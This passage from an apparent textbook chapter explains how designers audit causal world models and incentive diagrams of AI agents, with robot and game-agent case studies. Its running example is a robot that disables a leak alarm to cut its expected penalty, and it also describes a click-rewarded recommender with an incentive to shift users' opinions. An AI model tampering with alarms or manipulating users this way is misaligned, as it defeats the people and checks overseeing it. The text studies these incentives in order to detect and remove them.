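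Schulte and Poupart then argue that an online agent satisfies this condition. The policy that collects its data and the policy it is learning use the same observations, so the agent has access to whatever caused its actions. This remains true if it sometimes acts at random to explore, or learns from a stored record of its earlier behaviour. Logged data can also qualify if nothing relevant is hidden. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first trained on games between human experts, which qualify because the whole board is visible to everyone.

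For an agent with a small readable network, the weak step is the claim that the agent is transparent to itself. Suppose a robot's controller starts the pump when a microphone picks up dripping, but the robot's causal network has no node for sound. The robot's own records then have the same flaw as the porter's, unless its other observations make up for the missing sound. The records' reliability depends on whether the model includes the causes of the action, and it may not include them even when the action is the robot's own.

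The argument can also fail when an action and its effect fall in the same time step. If a car brakes and its brake light comes on in the same step, a model may treat the light as part of the situation in which the driver decided to brake, and so condition on an effect of the action.

Kori and Russo give matching conditions for reading an action-conditioned prediction as the result of an intervention:

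- consistency, meaning that the outcome observed after an action is the one that setting the action from outside would have produced;
- positivity, meaning that every action has some chance of being taken in every relevant state;
- randomised actions or, more generally, no unmeasured common cause of action and outcome given the state.

Otherwise the prediction is only a conditional probability. Schulte and Poupart's argument supplies the third condition. Positivity has to come from exploration, because a robot that starts the pump during every leak never learns what a leak does when the pump is off.

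Even when all three conditions hold, they cover only the effects of the agent's actions. Counterfactual questions that start from a known outcome, such as whether a player who missed would have scored by passing, still need a structural causal model. A robot whose only action is to press the test button can learn what the button does, but it observes leaks and floor damage passively, so the direction of the arrow between them is as uncertain as in any other observational data.

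## How designers inspect the network

A robot that learned its network only from records may be deployed with the graph A → L → F instead of the correct one, A ← L → F. More records would not reveal the mistake, but designers who can inspect the model have several chances to find it before the robot tampers with the alarm.

### Why designers want a model they can audit

An agent with a harmless goal can still do harm if its world model is wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination.

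Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the world model one of three parts of a safety guarantee. The other two are a specification, which defines acceptable effects mathematically, and a verifier, which proves that the agent meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The proof holds only relative to the world model. Suppose the robot's specification requires the risk of floor damage to stay below 3% a night. With the reversed network, a verifier would calculate a risk of 2.9% and approve a plan to switch off the alarm. The real risk would be 9.8%, even though the proof contained no mistake.

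Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of the model, or monitor them while the system runs. They rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
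- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with machine learning, which human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: formal proofs show that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
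- Level 5: there is no world model, because the safety specification covers every possible world.

Dreamer's learned simulator would be at level 1. A causal Bayesian network reaches level 3 only after experts have audited all of it. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Uncertainty about the model makes the guarantee uncertain too. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If each step is one night and ε is one in a thousand, a guarantee for a year holds with probability at least 0.69.

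The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists AI safety research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The priorities include world models with formal guarantees, which range from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws and "remain challenging to construct".

### Reading the arrows and the gaps

The simplest check is to read each arrow as a causal claim. In the robot's network, an arrow A → L means that the alarm causes leaks, which a plumber can reject without statistics. The check assumes that each node represents what its label describes. If the agent invented the variables, that assumption needs separate evidence.

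A wrong arrow can also look reasonable. In the third graph that fits the records, F → L → A, floor damage causes leaks. A reader might accept this because a sagging floor can crack a pipe.

A missing arrow is also a claim. The robot's network has no arrow from the alarm to the floor, which means that changing the alarm while holding the leak fixed never changes the floor. If an electrician has connected the alarm to a drainage pump, that claim is false, and someone who knows the wiring can point out the error. But a network usually has far more missing arrows than drawn ones. Thirty variables form 435 pairs, and if no variable has more than three parents, at least 345 of those pairs have no arrow.

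Designers who read the network can catch errors that conflict with what people know about the mechanisms. They cannot catch a wrong number this way, and they will notice a missing variable, such as rain through an open window, only if they think of it.

### Asking what an action would do

Designers can also run interventional queries on the network before the robot goes into service. Writing down the expected answers first helps, because people can easily justify a number they have already seen.

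| Question | Robot's network, A → L → F | Correct network, A ← L → F |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of damage if someone silences the alarm | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Probability of a leak if someone sets off the alarm | 0.667 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an alarm if there is certain to be a leak | 0.135 | 0.9 |
| Probability of an alarm if there is certain to be no leak | 0.135 | 0.05 |
| Risk of damage if there is certain to be no leak | 0.02 | 0.02 |

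The first four answers from the robot's network should worry anyone who knows the building. The third and fourth imply that leaks have no effect on the alarm. The last answer is correct, so a designer who asked only about stopping leaks would find nothing wrong.

These questions can reveal errors that are hard to see in the graph, including those caused by several plausible arrows in a row. They also show what the robot would do. Suppose the penalty is 100 for floor damage and 1 for disconnecting the alarm. The expected penalty for damage is 9.8 with the alarm connected, and in the robot's network it falls to 2.9 once the alarm is disconnected. The robot disconnects the alarm because this reduction of 6.9 is larger than the penalty of 1.

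The designers' expectations limit what this check can find. If they share the network's mistake, the answers will look right to them.

### Checking the evidence for rows and for rival graphs

Designers next check how much data supports each row. In the 100 nights of records described earlier, the pipe leaked on ten nights and the floor was damaged on eight of them. With a uniform prior, the estimate for the floor's "leak" row is 0.75, with a central 95% range of 0.48 to 0.94. The designers' figure of 0.8 is plausible, but so are many other values in that range. The counts also show whether any rows have no data.

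Designers cannot detect the reversed arrow from the counts. In the robot's table for leaks, the "alarm" row is based on 14 nights and the "no alarm" row on 86, which is as much evidence as they would expect for a correct table. To find the error, they need to know which other graphs fit the data and how probable each one is.

Suppose the learner considers the fork and both chains equally probable. Disconnecting the alarm saves 6.9 if the graph is A → L → F, and nothing if it is the fork or F → L → A. The expected saving is therefore 2.3, which is more than the cost of 1, so the robot would disconnect the alarm even if it reported its uncertainty accurately. Disconnecting stops being worthwhile only when the probability of A → L → F drops below 1/6.9, or about 0.145.

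If the robot presses the test button once and finds no leak, the probability of A → L → F falls from 0.333 to 0.156, just above the limit. A second press with the same result lowers it to 0.064, and the robot leaves the alarm alone. A designer who sees only the single best graph would not know that a good plan needs two presses.

For larger networks, Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network to sample causal models in proportion to their probability given the data. More computation brings the samples closer to the true probabilities. Their test for level 2 also works here. An expert draws a graph, and the designers check whether the learner assigns it a reasonable probability. If the probability is near zero, either the data contain strong evidence against the graph or the learner's assumptions have ruled it out.

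### Correcting the arrow

Once the designers find the wrong arrow, they replace A → L with L → A. The tables for these two variables also have to change, because the leak no longer has a parent and the alarm now has one. The designers can calculate the new entries from the old ones, which recovers the original 0.1 for a leak and 0.9 and 0.05 for the alarm. The floor's table stays the same.

The robot then recalculates its plan, using the expected cost of each option:

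| Network | Leave the alarm connected | Disconnect the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A → L → F | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| A ← L → F | 9.8 | 10.8 |

The repair needs no new data or retraining. Comparing the robot's other plans before and after the repair is also worthwhile, because a correction can have unintended consequences. Here the robot's response to a ringing alarm stays the same, because the original and corrected networks give the same probability of a leak after an alarm and the same effect of a leak on the floor.

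### What the agent has reason to control

So far, the designers have found the bad plan by calculating its expected cost. They can also look for a motive in the graph alone by drawing a causal influence diagram, which adds decision and utility nodes to the causal network. A decision node has no probability table, because the agent chooses the rule for that decision, called its policy. Arrows into a decision node come from whatever the agent can observe before deciding. A utility node gives the score the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave it.

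Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to predict what a system trained on a given objective would use, respond to or try to influence. Their most useful test for the robot concerns the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by changing X. Formally, for some decision $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

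$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

In the robot's network, the best policy is to disconnect the alarm, with an expected cost of 3.9. If the robot still incurred the cost of disconnecting it but the alarm behaved as if it were connected, the expected cost would rise to 10.8. The difference of 6.9 comes entirely from the alarm, so the robot has an incentive to control it. In the correct network, the best policy is to leave the alarm alone, with an expected cost of 9.8. If the alarm fell silent anyway, the expected cost would still be 9.8, so the robot has no incentive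 to control it.

The graphical test gives the same result without any numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U. Here, D has an arrow to the alarm A, and the floor F has an arrow to U. In the reversed network, the path is D → A → L → F → U. In the correct network, the path from D ends at A. Such a path is necessary because if D cannot affect X, X has the same value under every decision, and if X cannot affect U, changing X makes no difference to U.

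The path returns if the designers penalise the alarm for ringing. Suppose the tenants complain about noise and the designers add a penalty of 10 for each night the alarm rings. This creates the path D → A → U in the correct network. The alarm rings on 13.5% of nights, so disconnecting it reduces the expected penalty by 1.35, which outweighs the loss of 1 from disconnecting it. Any penalty above about 7.4 makes disconnecting the alarm the better choice. If the designers instead penalise leaks that a plumber has confirmed, there is no path from D through the penalty, because disconnecting the alarm does not affect the pipe.

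Everitt and colleagues use the same kind of repair for a system that recommends posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both affect clicks. A system rewarded for clicks therefore has an incentive to change the user's opinions, perhaps because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The proposed redesign instead rewards the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked. If it learned from users whose opinions had already shifted, its predictions would partly reward the shift.

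Three other criteria concern what an agent would like to know, respond to or control. To apply them to the robot, we need a decision with an observation. Suppose the robot hears whether the alarm is ringing and then decides whether to close a stop valve (V). Closing the valve would prevent any damage from the leak but lower the utility by 26. We add the arrows A → V and V → F, and an arrow from V to the utility for the loss of 26. The valve has to act on the floor because an arrow from the valve to the leak would create a cycle, L → A → V → L.

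| Criterion | Question | Graphical test | Variables that pass in the valve diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing X first? | Add an arrow from X to the decision. X is not d-separated from the utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations | Leak, alarm |
| Response incentive | Would every optimal policy change its decision in response to some change in X? | A directed path from X to the decision, after removing arrows from useless observations | Leak, alarm |
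| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could choose how X behaves? | A directed path from X to the utility, after the same removal | Leak, alarm, floor |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the decision affect the utility through X? | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility | Floor |

The designers can calculate how much the information is worth. After an alarm, closing the valve reduces expected damage by 0.667 × (0.8 − 0.02) × 100 = 52, for a net gain of 26. Since the alarm rings on 13.5% of nights, hearing it is worth about 3.5 a night. A perfect leak detector would be worth 5.2, so the designers should pay at most 1.7 a night to add one to the existing alarm. With such a detector, the robot would learn nothing more from the alarm, and the response incentive on the alarm would disappear.

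Designers sometimes want a response incentive. A robot should respond to leaks, and Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system should respond to its shutdown button. In other cases, the incentive is a sign of unfairness. In their example, a university predicts students' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not. The best predictor therefore ignores gender but responds to race through the school. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions. Removing the predictor's access to the school removes this incentive.

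The graph shows which incentives are possible, but designers need the numbers to determine their strength and direction. Suppose we add the valve decision to the diagram for disconnecting the alarm and treat the robot's rule for the valve as fixed. The correct network then contains the path D → A → V → F → U, so the robot has an incentive to control the alarm. But that incentive is to keep the alarm working, because disconnecting it would lose the 3.5 a night.

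The absence of a path is stronger evidence than its presence, because it rules out the incentive whatever the probability tables contain. It does not rule out side effects, such as closing the valve and cutting off the sprinklers when nothing about the sprinklers affects the robot's score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, although the graphical criteria are the same for both.

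All these tests require a correct causal graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it sounds, because designers choose many of the relevant arrows when they decide what the agent observes and what earns it a reward. But designers don't choose the arrow between the leak and the alarm, so it makes sense to run the test on both the robot's network, to see what the robot is likely to attempt, and their own, to see what would actually earn a reward. If a path appears in only one network, someone should resolve the disagreement before deployment.

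### How wrong a number would have to be

Nobody knows the entries of a table exactly, so designers also need to know which errors would change a decision. They find out through sensitivity analysis, in which they vary an entry and recalculate the plan.

Let $q$ be the false-alarm rate. The expected saving from closing the valve after an alarm is

$$S(q)=78\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.9q}.$$

The 78 is the expected damage that a leak adds, and the fraction is the probability of a leak given an alarm. At the current false-alarm rate of 0.05, the saving is 52. It falls to 39 at a rate of 0.1 and to 26, the cost of closing the valve, at 0.2. The robot should therefore close the valve unless false alarms are more than four times as common as the designers think. Levine describes a similar switch for a doctor choosing between two treatments, where the best choice changes at the probability that gives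 both the same expected utility.

The table compares the other entries' switching points with the 95% ranges, which again come from uniform priors and the 100 nights of records.

| Entry | Value in the model | Value at which the decision changes | 95% range from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Probability of a leak | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Probability of an alarm during a leak | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
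| Probability of damage during a leak | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Probability of damage without a leak | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

None of the ranges includes its switching point, so an error in any single entry probably wouldn't change the decision. The range for the probability of damage during a leak comes closest to including its switching point, because that probability is estimated from only ten leaks. Designers who wanted more certainty would learn more from inspecting floors after leaks than from recording hundreds of quiet nights.

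Several small errors can together change a decision that none of them would change alone. For example, if false alarms are twice as common as the model assumes and leaks are half as common, the saving falls to 25 and the robot should leave the valve open.

Varying the numbers in a network does not test whether its arrows are correct. In the reversed network, the plan to disconnect the alarm looks very robust, because the cost of floor damage would have to fall from 100 to below 14.5 before the robot abandoned it. A sensitivity analysis should therefore cover rival graphs as well as table entries. The earlier calculation did this for A → L → F by finding how probable that graph could be before the robot acted on it.

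### How well people read causal diagrams

These checks depend on people using the network correctly. The most direct experiments tested whether causal diagrams help members of the public make everyday decisions, and the results were mixed.

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a text or a diagram describing the causes of weight gain. Both the text and the diagram made people less likely to choose the correct answer, which was to maintain a healthy diet. A second experiment asked how a man with type 2 diabetes could control his blood sugar. The diagram helped people with no experience of managing diabetes considerably. Among the 23 people who had the disease, accuracy was lower with the diagram (50%) than without it (62%), but the group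 was too small to conclude much from this difference.

The diagrams had similar effects on confidence. In a third experiment, they lowered the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%, but raised the share among newcomers to diabetes from 42% to 69%. People could also use causal information when they had no prior beliefs about the subject. In a fourth experiment, 92% correctly used a diagram to work out which switches would speed up a conveyor belt.

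In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) suspected that the earlier diagrams contained too much information. They tested 12 familiar topics, such as saving money and choosing a college, using diagrams with 12 nodes each. One group saw the whole diagram and another saw only the paths relevant to the question. In another experiment, people saw the whole diagram with those paths highlighted.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, returned to familiar health and finance questions and asked people to explain their choices. People who saw a diagram still drew on their own experience and ideas about what would be easy to do, but those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more likely to answer correctly. Among people who read text instead, those whose beliefs partly matched the information tended to do worse.

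The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the main comparisons.

| Experiment | People | No information | Whole diagram | Relevant part shown or highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: weight | 1,718 | 88.8 | 80.1 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues: diabetes, no experience | 559 | 69.9 | 86.6 | – |
| Kleinberg and Marsh: 12 topics, part shown | 300 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
| Kleinberg and Marsh: 12 topics, part highlighted | 300 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 81.1 |
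| Kleinberg and colleagues: health and finance | 337 | 61.6 | 50.1 | – |

Whoever cuts a diagram down to the relevant part can also influence the reader's conclusion. In another of Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments, food advertising affected diet and diet affected weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people chose to act on diet, the direct cause. With a diagram of only this chain, 55% did, and 44% chose to avoid the advertisements.

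Other research compares people's probability judgements with the probabilities the network computes. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists three known errors: people neglect independences the graph implies, fail to explain causes away, and draw overly cautious conclusions.

Explaining away matters when two causes share an effect. Suppose the noisy-OR figures given earlier apply and rain comes through the window on one night in ten. If the floor is damaged, the probability of a leak is 0.57, but it drops to 0.16 if the robot then learns that rain came in. An auditor who neglected this would think the robot assigned far too low a probability to a pipe leak. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, studied such judgements using a fictional fever carried by three kinds of mosquito. They note that people generally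 explain causes away, but less than the network implies. Their results suggest that people fall short partly because they assume the causes strengthen each other, and partly because some of the changes in probability are too small to seem important.

An auditor can make a different mistake with the leak network. Once the robot knows that the pipe is leaking, the alarm should not change its estimate of the floor's state. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* describes experiments with the same fork-shaped structure, in which people judged one effect more likely when the other was present, even though they already knew whether the cause was present. An auditor who reasons this way might wrongly ask for an arrow from the alarm to the floor.

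These results are a good reason to leave the calculations to software and ask people about single arrows and rows, where they can draw directly on what they know. They are weaker evidence about whether an audit would succeed, because the participants chose advice for fictional people and the researchers assumed that the diagrams were right. In an audit the diagram may be wrong, and the auditor needs the kind of prior knowledge that hindered the participants. None of these experiments measured how often an expert notices a reversed arrow, and none used the world model of a working agent, as user studies of particular agents do.

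### Networks too large to read

The leak network has three nodes, and anyone can check it in a minute. A robot that manages a whole building might need thousands. Kleinberg and Marsh mention a British government map of the causes of obesity that has more than 100 nodes, and they found that people gained nothing from whole diagrams with only 12. A network of 1,000 variables with at most three parents each has up to 3,000 arrows, which a patient team could read. But it also has at least 496,500 pairs of variables without an arrow, and checking them at one minute per pair would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

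Designers can query a large network instead of reading it, just as they can query a black-box simulator by running it. With the graph, they can also find the part of the model that matters for a question and prove that the rest is irrelevant. For example, to find the risk to the floor after someone silences the alarm, software can delete the arrows into the alarm and then drop every variable that has no directed path to the floor, without changing the answer. In the correct leak network, only the leak and the floor remain. The designers can then read this smaller graph, which is close to what helped people most in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments.

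Software can also check every variable in a network with thousands of nodes for a path from a decision through that variable to the utility, because this only involves following arrows. Calculating probabilities can be much harder, for the reasons given earlier. In a network of a thousand yes-or-no variables, there are also nearly two million ways to set one variable and ask about another, so someone has to decide which answers a person should examine.

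Queries work well when designers know what they are worried about. They are less effective at finding errors nobody suspects, and they cannot reveal a variable the model leaves out. Even the relevant part of the network may be too large to read if hundreds of variables affect the floor. Querying therefore provides less assurance than the full expert audit that Dalrymple and colleagues require for level 3.

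There may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially in models of people. Designers can keep such a model readable by not trying to predict exactly what a person will do. They could list several ways the night porter might behave, such as checking the pipes every hour, only after an alarm, or never, without giving any of them a probability. The verifier then has to show that the robot's plan is safe in every case. This avoids a complicated model of the porter, but the robot may have to reject plans that would work well with the building's actual porter.

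## Agents built with explicit causal models

The leak network is invented, but researchers have built robots and game-playing agents around similar causal models. Some of these models have a probability table for every variable. Others have a readable graph but rely on neural networks or a physics simulator for predictions, so a designer can check less of the model.

### Robots that explain why a cube fell

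The robots in *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) have the models that most resemble the leak network. In one task, a robot stacks one cube on another. The researchers chose six variables for this task: how far the upper cube is off-centre in each horizontal direction, the height from which it drops, the colours of the two cubes, and whether the upper cube stays on top. They chose eight variables for a second task, in which a robot drops a ball into a plate, bowl or glass.

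Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated 20,000 cube drops and 800,000 ball drops at random positions. Randomizing the positions rules out hidden common causes of position and outcome, for the same reason that the building robot should press its test button on random nights. They then divided the continuous quantities into intervals with equal numbers of samples, because many graph-learning algorithms do not let a discrete variable have a continuous parent. They learned the arrows with an algorithm that, like PC, tests for independences, and filled in the tables by counting. They assume that the resulting graph is correct or that someone has corrected it by hand.

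When a cube falls, the robot searches for the nearest position that would probably have worked. It tries changing one variable, then more, and stops at the first combination of values whose probability of success is above a threshold. It explains the failure as the difference between that combination and the actual one, for example that the upper cube was too high and too far to the right.

Such an explanation suggests that this cube would have stayed up in the better position, but the probabilities in the table cannot guarantee that. Suppose the cube fell from a position where half of all drops succeed, and the nearest acceptable position has a success rate of 80%. Then between 30% and 50% of all drops would fail in the first position but succeed in the second. Moving the cube would therefore have prevented between 60% and 100% of the failures in the first position, but the robot gives the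 same explanation for all of them.

The simulations contained only falling objects, not a robot. To test whether the cube model transferred to real equipment, the researchers ran 180 trials on each of two robots, one with a gripper and one with a suction cup. Without retraining, the models were 70% accurate for cubes and 72% accurate for balls.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, ran the same search before the drop. If the planned position's probability of success is below a threshold, the system moves the cube to the middle of the nearest intervals that pass it. The model for a single cube has four variables: the two offsets, the height and the outcome. With five intervals for each offset and three for the height, the outcome's conditional probability table has 75 rows. The 40,000 simulated drops used for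 training average about 530 per row, so sparse data are not a problem.

In simulated tests, 74% of the drops failed without corrections and 1.9% failed with them. However, the uncorrected positions were random, so a robot that aimed for the centre would presumably avoid most of these failures without a causal model. The experiment did not include that comparison. The model missed fewer than 1% of the failures, but it predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded. The researchers accept these false alarms because an unnecessary correction is less of a problem than a fallen cube.

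They then extended the model to towers with three added cubes, which required 12 variables and 800,000 simulated runs. They compared this extended model with a one-cube model that the system applied to each cube in turn.

| Method | Towers that fell | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 81% | – |
| One-cube model, used three times | 18% | 40,000 |
| Three-cube model | 20% | 800,000 |

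The larger model was a poor predictor. It predicted that 98% of the uncorrected towers would fall and was correct for 82.4% of the towers, while always predicting a fall would have been correct for 80.9%. The system could still use it to prevent failures because the model only had to identify some safe positions.

The model's main advantage was that it could trace a failure to an earlier action. In one example, the first cube was far to the left, and in three real trials the tower fell once after the second cube and twice after the third. The model correctly identified the first cube's position as the cause. A model of only the latest drop could not do this because it has no variable for that position.

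Even with only 12 variables, the tables became hard to read. If the third cube's outcome depended on all six offsets, its table would have 5,625 rows, despite using only three intervals for each of the last two offsets. The researchers displayed the one-cube table as a coloured chart but left out the larger one because the outcome had too many parents.

The learned graphs are also easy to misread without knowing how the researchers collected the data. An arrow ran from drop height to outcome in the first experiment but disappeared in the second, where most cubes dropped from lower heights. A designer who generalized from the second graph would wrongly conclude that height never matters. The three-cube graph also has an arrow from the second cube's success to the third's, which Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro attribute to ending each trial as soon as a cube fell.

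### A physics simulator in place of the tables

In *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) describe a system, later named COBRA-PPM, for a robot that stacks blocks. The system simulates possible outcomes when it has to choose an action, so the robot does not need to store the probability of every outcome in advance. They object that the earlier robots' models have no variables for the number, size or mass of the blocks, so the models must be retrained for a new kind of block. Those models also do not separately represent errors made by the camera and the arm.

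Cannizzaro and colleagues chose the variables and drew the graph themselves. At each step, the graph includes the true state of the tower, the camera's measurement, the robot's action and the random errors in measuring and acting. The tower's state consists of the position, dimensions and mass of every block, and the robot cannot observe it directly. A physics simulator determines how one state leads to the next. They wrote the rest of the model in Pyro, a programming language for probability models. Similarly, the building robot's model could replace the floor's table with a simulation of water spreading across the boards.

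To place a block, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It measures the tower and considers where the blocks might really be, given the camera's usual error.
2. It lays a 5-by-5 grid of candidate positions over the top block.
3. For each candidate, it sets the action by intervention, adds random arm error and simulates the result. Using 50 samples, it estimates the probability that the tower will stay up.
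4. It keeps the candidates with a probability of at least 0.8 that are also within 0.2 of the best one, and aims for the centre of that group.

The main test used a simulated Toyota household robot and 50 randomly generated towers of two blocks. The robot tried to add a third block to each tower ten times. It succeeded in 94.2% of attempts with the causal system, compared with 74.4% with a simple rule that always aimed for the centre of the top block. Without the arm's errors, the causal system succeeded with all 50 towers and the simple rule with 35. The simple rule is harder to beat than random placement, but the centre of the top block can be the wrong place to aim if a lower block is off-centre, which the simulator can take into account.

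In a separate test with 1,000 towers, the system was 88.6% accurate at predicting whether each would stand. Of the towers it classified as stable, 95.5% were stable. The researchers appear to have used these same towers to choose the cutoff for calling a tower stable, so accuracy on new towers might be slightly lower.

The researchers also ran the system on a real Toyota robot without retuning it, including on tasks that required placing two blocks. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably the system works on a real robot.

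A designer can inspect this model's graph, the properties of the blocks and the assumed size of each error. The model uses a standard deviation of 1.57 cm for placement errors in every direction, but the measured values were 1.79 cm and 2.77 cm in the two horizontal directions and 0.15 cm vertically. Cannizzaro and colleagues noticed the mismatch but kept the simpler assumption because the system performed well. A designer could correct the assumed values directly, but would have to run the simulator to find out how likely a particular tower is to fall, because the model has no table that lists this probability.

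### Explaining an agent's plans

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may choose an action because of a reward many steps later. In 2020, Prashan Madumal and colleagues introduced the action influence model to explain such choices. The model has a separate set of causal equations for each action, so an explanation can trace that action's effects. The researchers tested the explanations on 120 people who watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. People who received causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received other kinds of explanation.

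Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, aimed to remove three limitations of this approach: experts had to supply the graph, the agent had to choose from a finite list of actions, and the model was too inaccurate for the agent to use in training.

Yu and colleagues still chose the variables themselves. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds, but their main example uses six to describe the state of the game: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the time. A seventh variable is the agent's choice of what to build. The agent receives one point for each new marine.

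The learner then decides which present variables affect each variable at the next step. It draws an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ under the following condition:

$$u_i\to v_j\quad\text{if and only if}\quad u_i\not\perp v_j\mid u_{-i}.$$

Here $u_{-i}$ stands for all the other present variables, including actions, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The arrow exists if $u_i$ still helps predict $v_j$ once the other present variables are known. Since arrows can only run forward in time, the learner does not have to choose between A → L and L → A, as the building robot did. The method assumes that faithfulness holds, that no relevant part of the present state is missing, and that variables within the next step do not affect one another.

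A neural network predicts each variable from its parents and gives each parent a weight that depends on the action. To explain an action, the system simulates several steps ahead and traces the paths from the present state to the reward. The explanation omits parents with low weights.

In one example, the agent increases its supply depots from 7 to 11. This allows it to increase its barracks from one to six over the next few steps, and the barracks then produce six marines. The full explanation lists all these changes and the amount of money at each stage. A shorter version, following a method from Madumal and colleagues, mentions only the six marines and the reward.

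Yu and colleagues built a simple environment with misleading correlations to check whether the learned dependencies were correct. Their method identified the dependencies under each action with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the weights without first learning a graph. In StarCraft II, the version without a learned graph gave explanations such as that the number of supply depots increases naturally with time.

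A graph with fewer arrows is easier to read but may leave out useful information. Yu and colleagues prove that, if the neural networks are well trained, removing arrows cannot improve the model's average prediction accuracy and may reduce it. To test the practical effect, they trained agents with their sparse model and with two dense models, which used every present variable to predict each next one. In all four environments, agents trained with the sparse model performed almost as well as those trained with the dense models. In three of the four, agents with any of these models learned faster or ended with higher scores than agents without a model. These results compare the agents' rewards and do not measure the difference in prediction accuracy.

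Yu and colleagues also found an error by reading the StarCraft II graph. The graph has no arrow from the number of workers to money at the next step, although players know that more workers collect more minerals. Yu and colleagues say the arrow is missing because the agent had not built enough extra workers to reveal the effect. An agent that plans with this graph has no reason to build workers for the income, so it may never collect the data needed to correct the error.

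### Language-model agents in a kitchen

Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can plan actions and write code for an agent. Their training often gives them a good deal of information about kitchens or computer games, but they can treat a correlation as a cause. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, Mercier (2025) tested whether a causal world model helps LLM-based agents explore a simulated kitchen in the 3D environment AI2-THOR.

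The agents used BISCUIT, a neural model that other researchers had already trained on this kitchen, rather than building their own causal graph. BISCUIT converts an image into hidden variables, predicts how an action will change them, and turns the result back into an image. It also indicates which variables the action affects. People had labelled groups of these variables by hand, for example as belonging to the microwave.

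Mercier compared four agents. Voyager sets itself tasks and saves successful programs as skills. Mindforge adds a memory of past events and explicit beliefs about the environment. Predforge, one of the two new agents, also receives BISCUIT's prediction before deciding whether to carry out a planned action.

Causalforge, the other new agent, uses BISCUIT to look for "surgical" interventions, which are preliminary actions that change the result of the planned action without disturbing unrelated objects. Opening the microwave door before trying to switch the microwave on is one example. Like the curiosity-driven agents described earlier, Causalforge chooses actions for what they might reveal about causes.

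The exploration score counts new skills and items, with more points for items that take more steps to obtain. The table gives average scores over 20 runs with a single agent in the kitchen.

| Agent | Use of the causal model | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | None | About 22 |
| Mindforge | None | Just under 19 |
| Predforge | Predicts the result of a planned action | About 22 |
| Causalforge | Selects surgical interventions | About 17.5 |

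Predictions from the causal model seem to have helped, since Predforge, which is Mindforge with those predictions added, did better than Mindforge. But it only matched Voyager, a simpler agent with no causal model. Mercier suggests that Mindforge's extra components gave the language model more opportunities to invent objects and actions that did not exist in such a small kitchen, and that the predictions prevented some of these mistakes.

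BISCUIT's images were mostly accurate, but the errors often affected important details, such as whether a burner was on or an egg was in the pan. Many of these errors arose before the model predicted anything. The average squared error was 681 when the model only encoded and decoded a real image, compared with 729 for a full prediction. A designer who inspected only the causal relationships would therefore miss errors in how the model encodes the scene, which are a major source of its mistakes.

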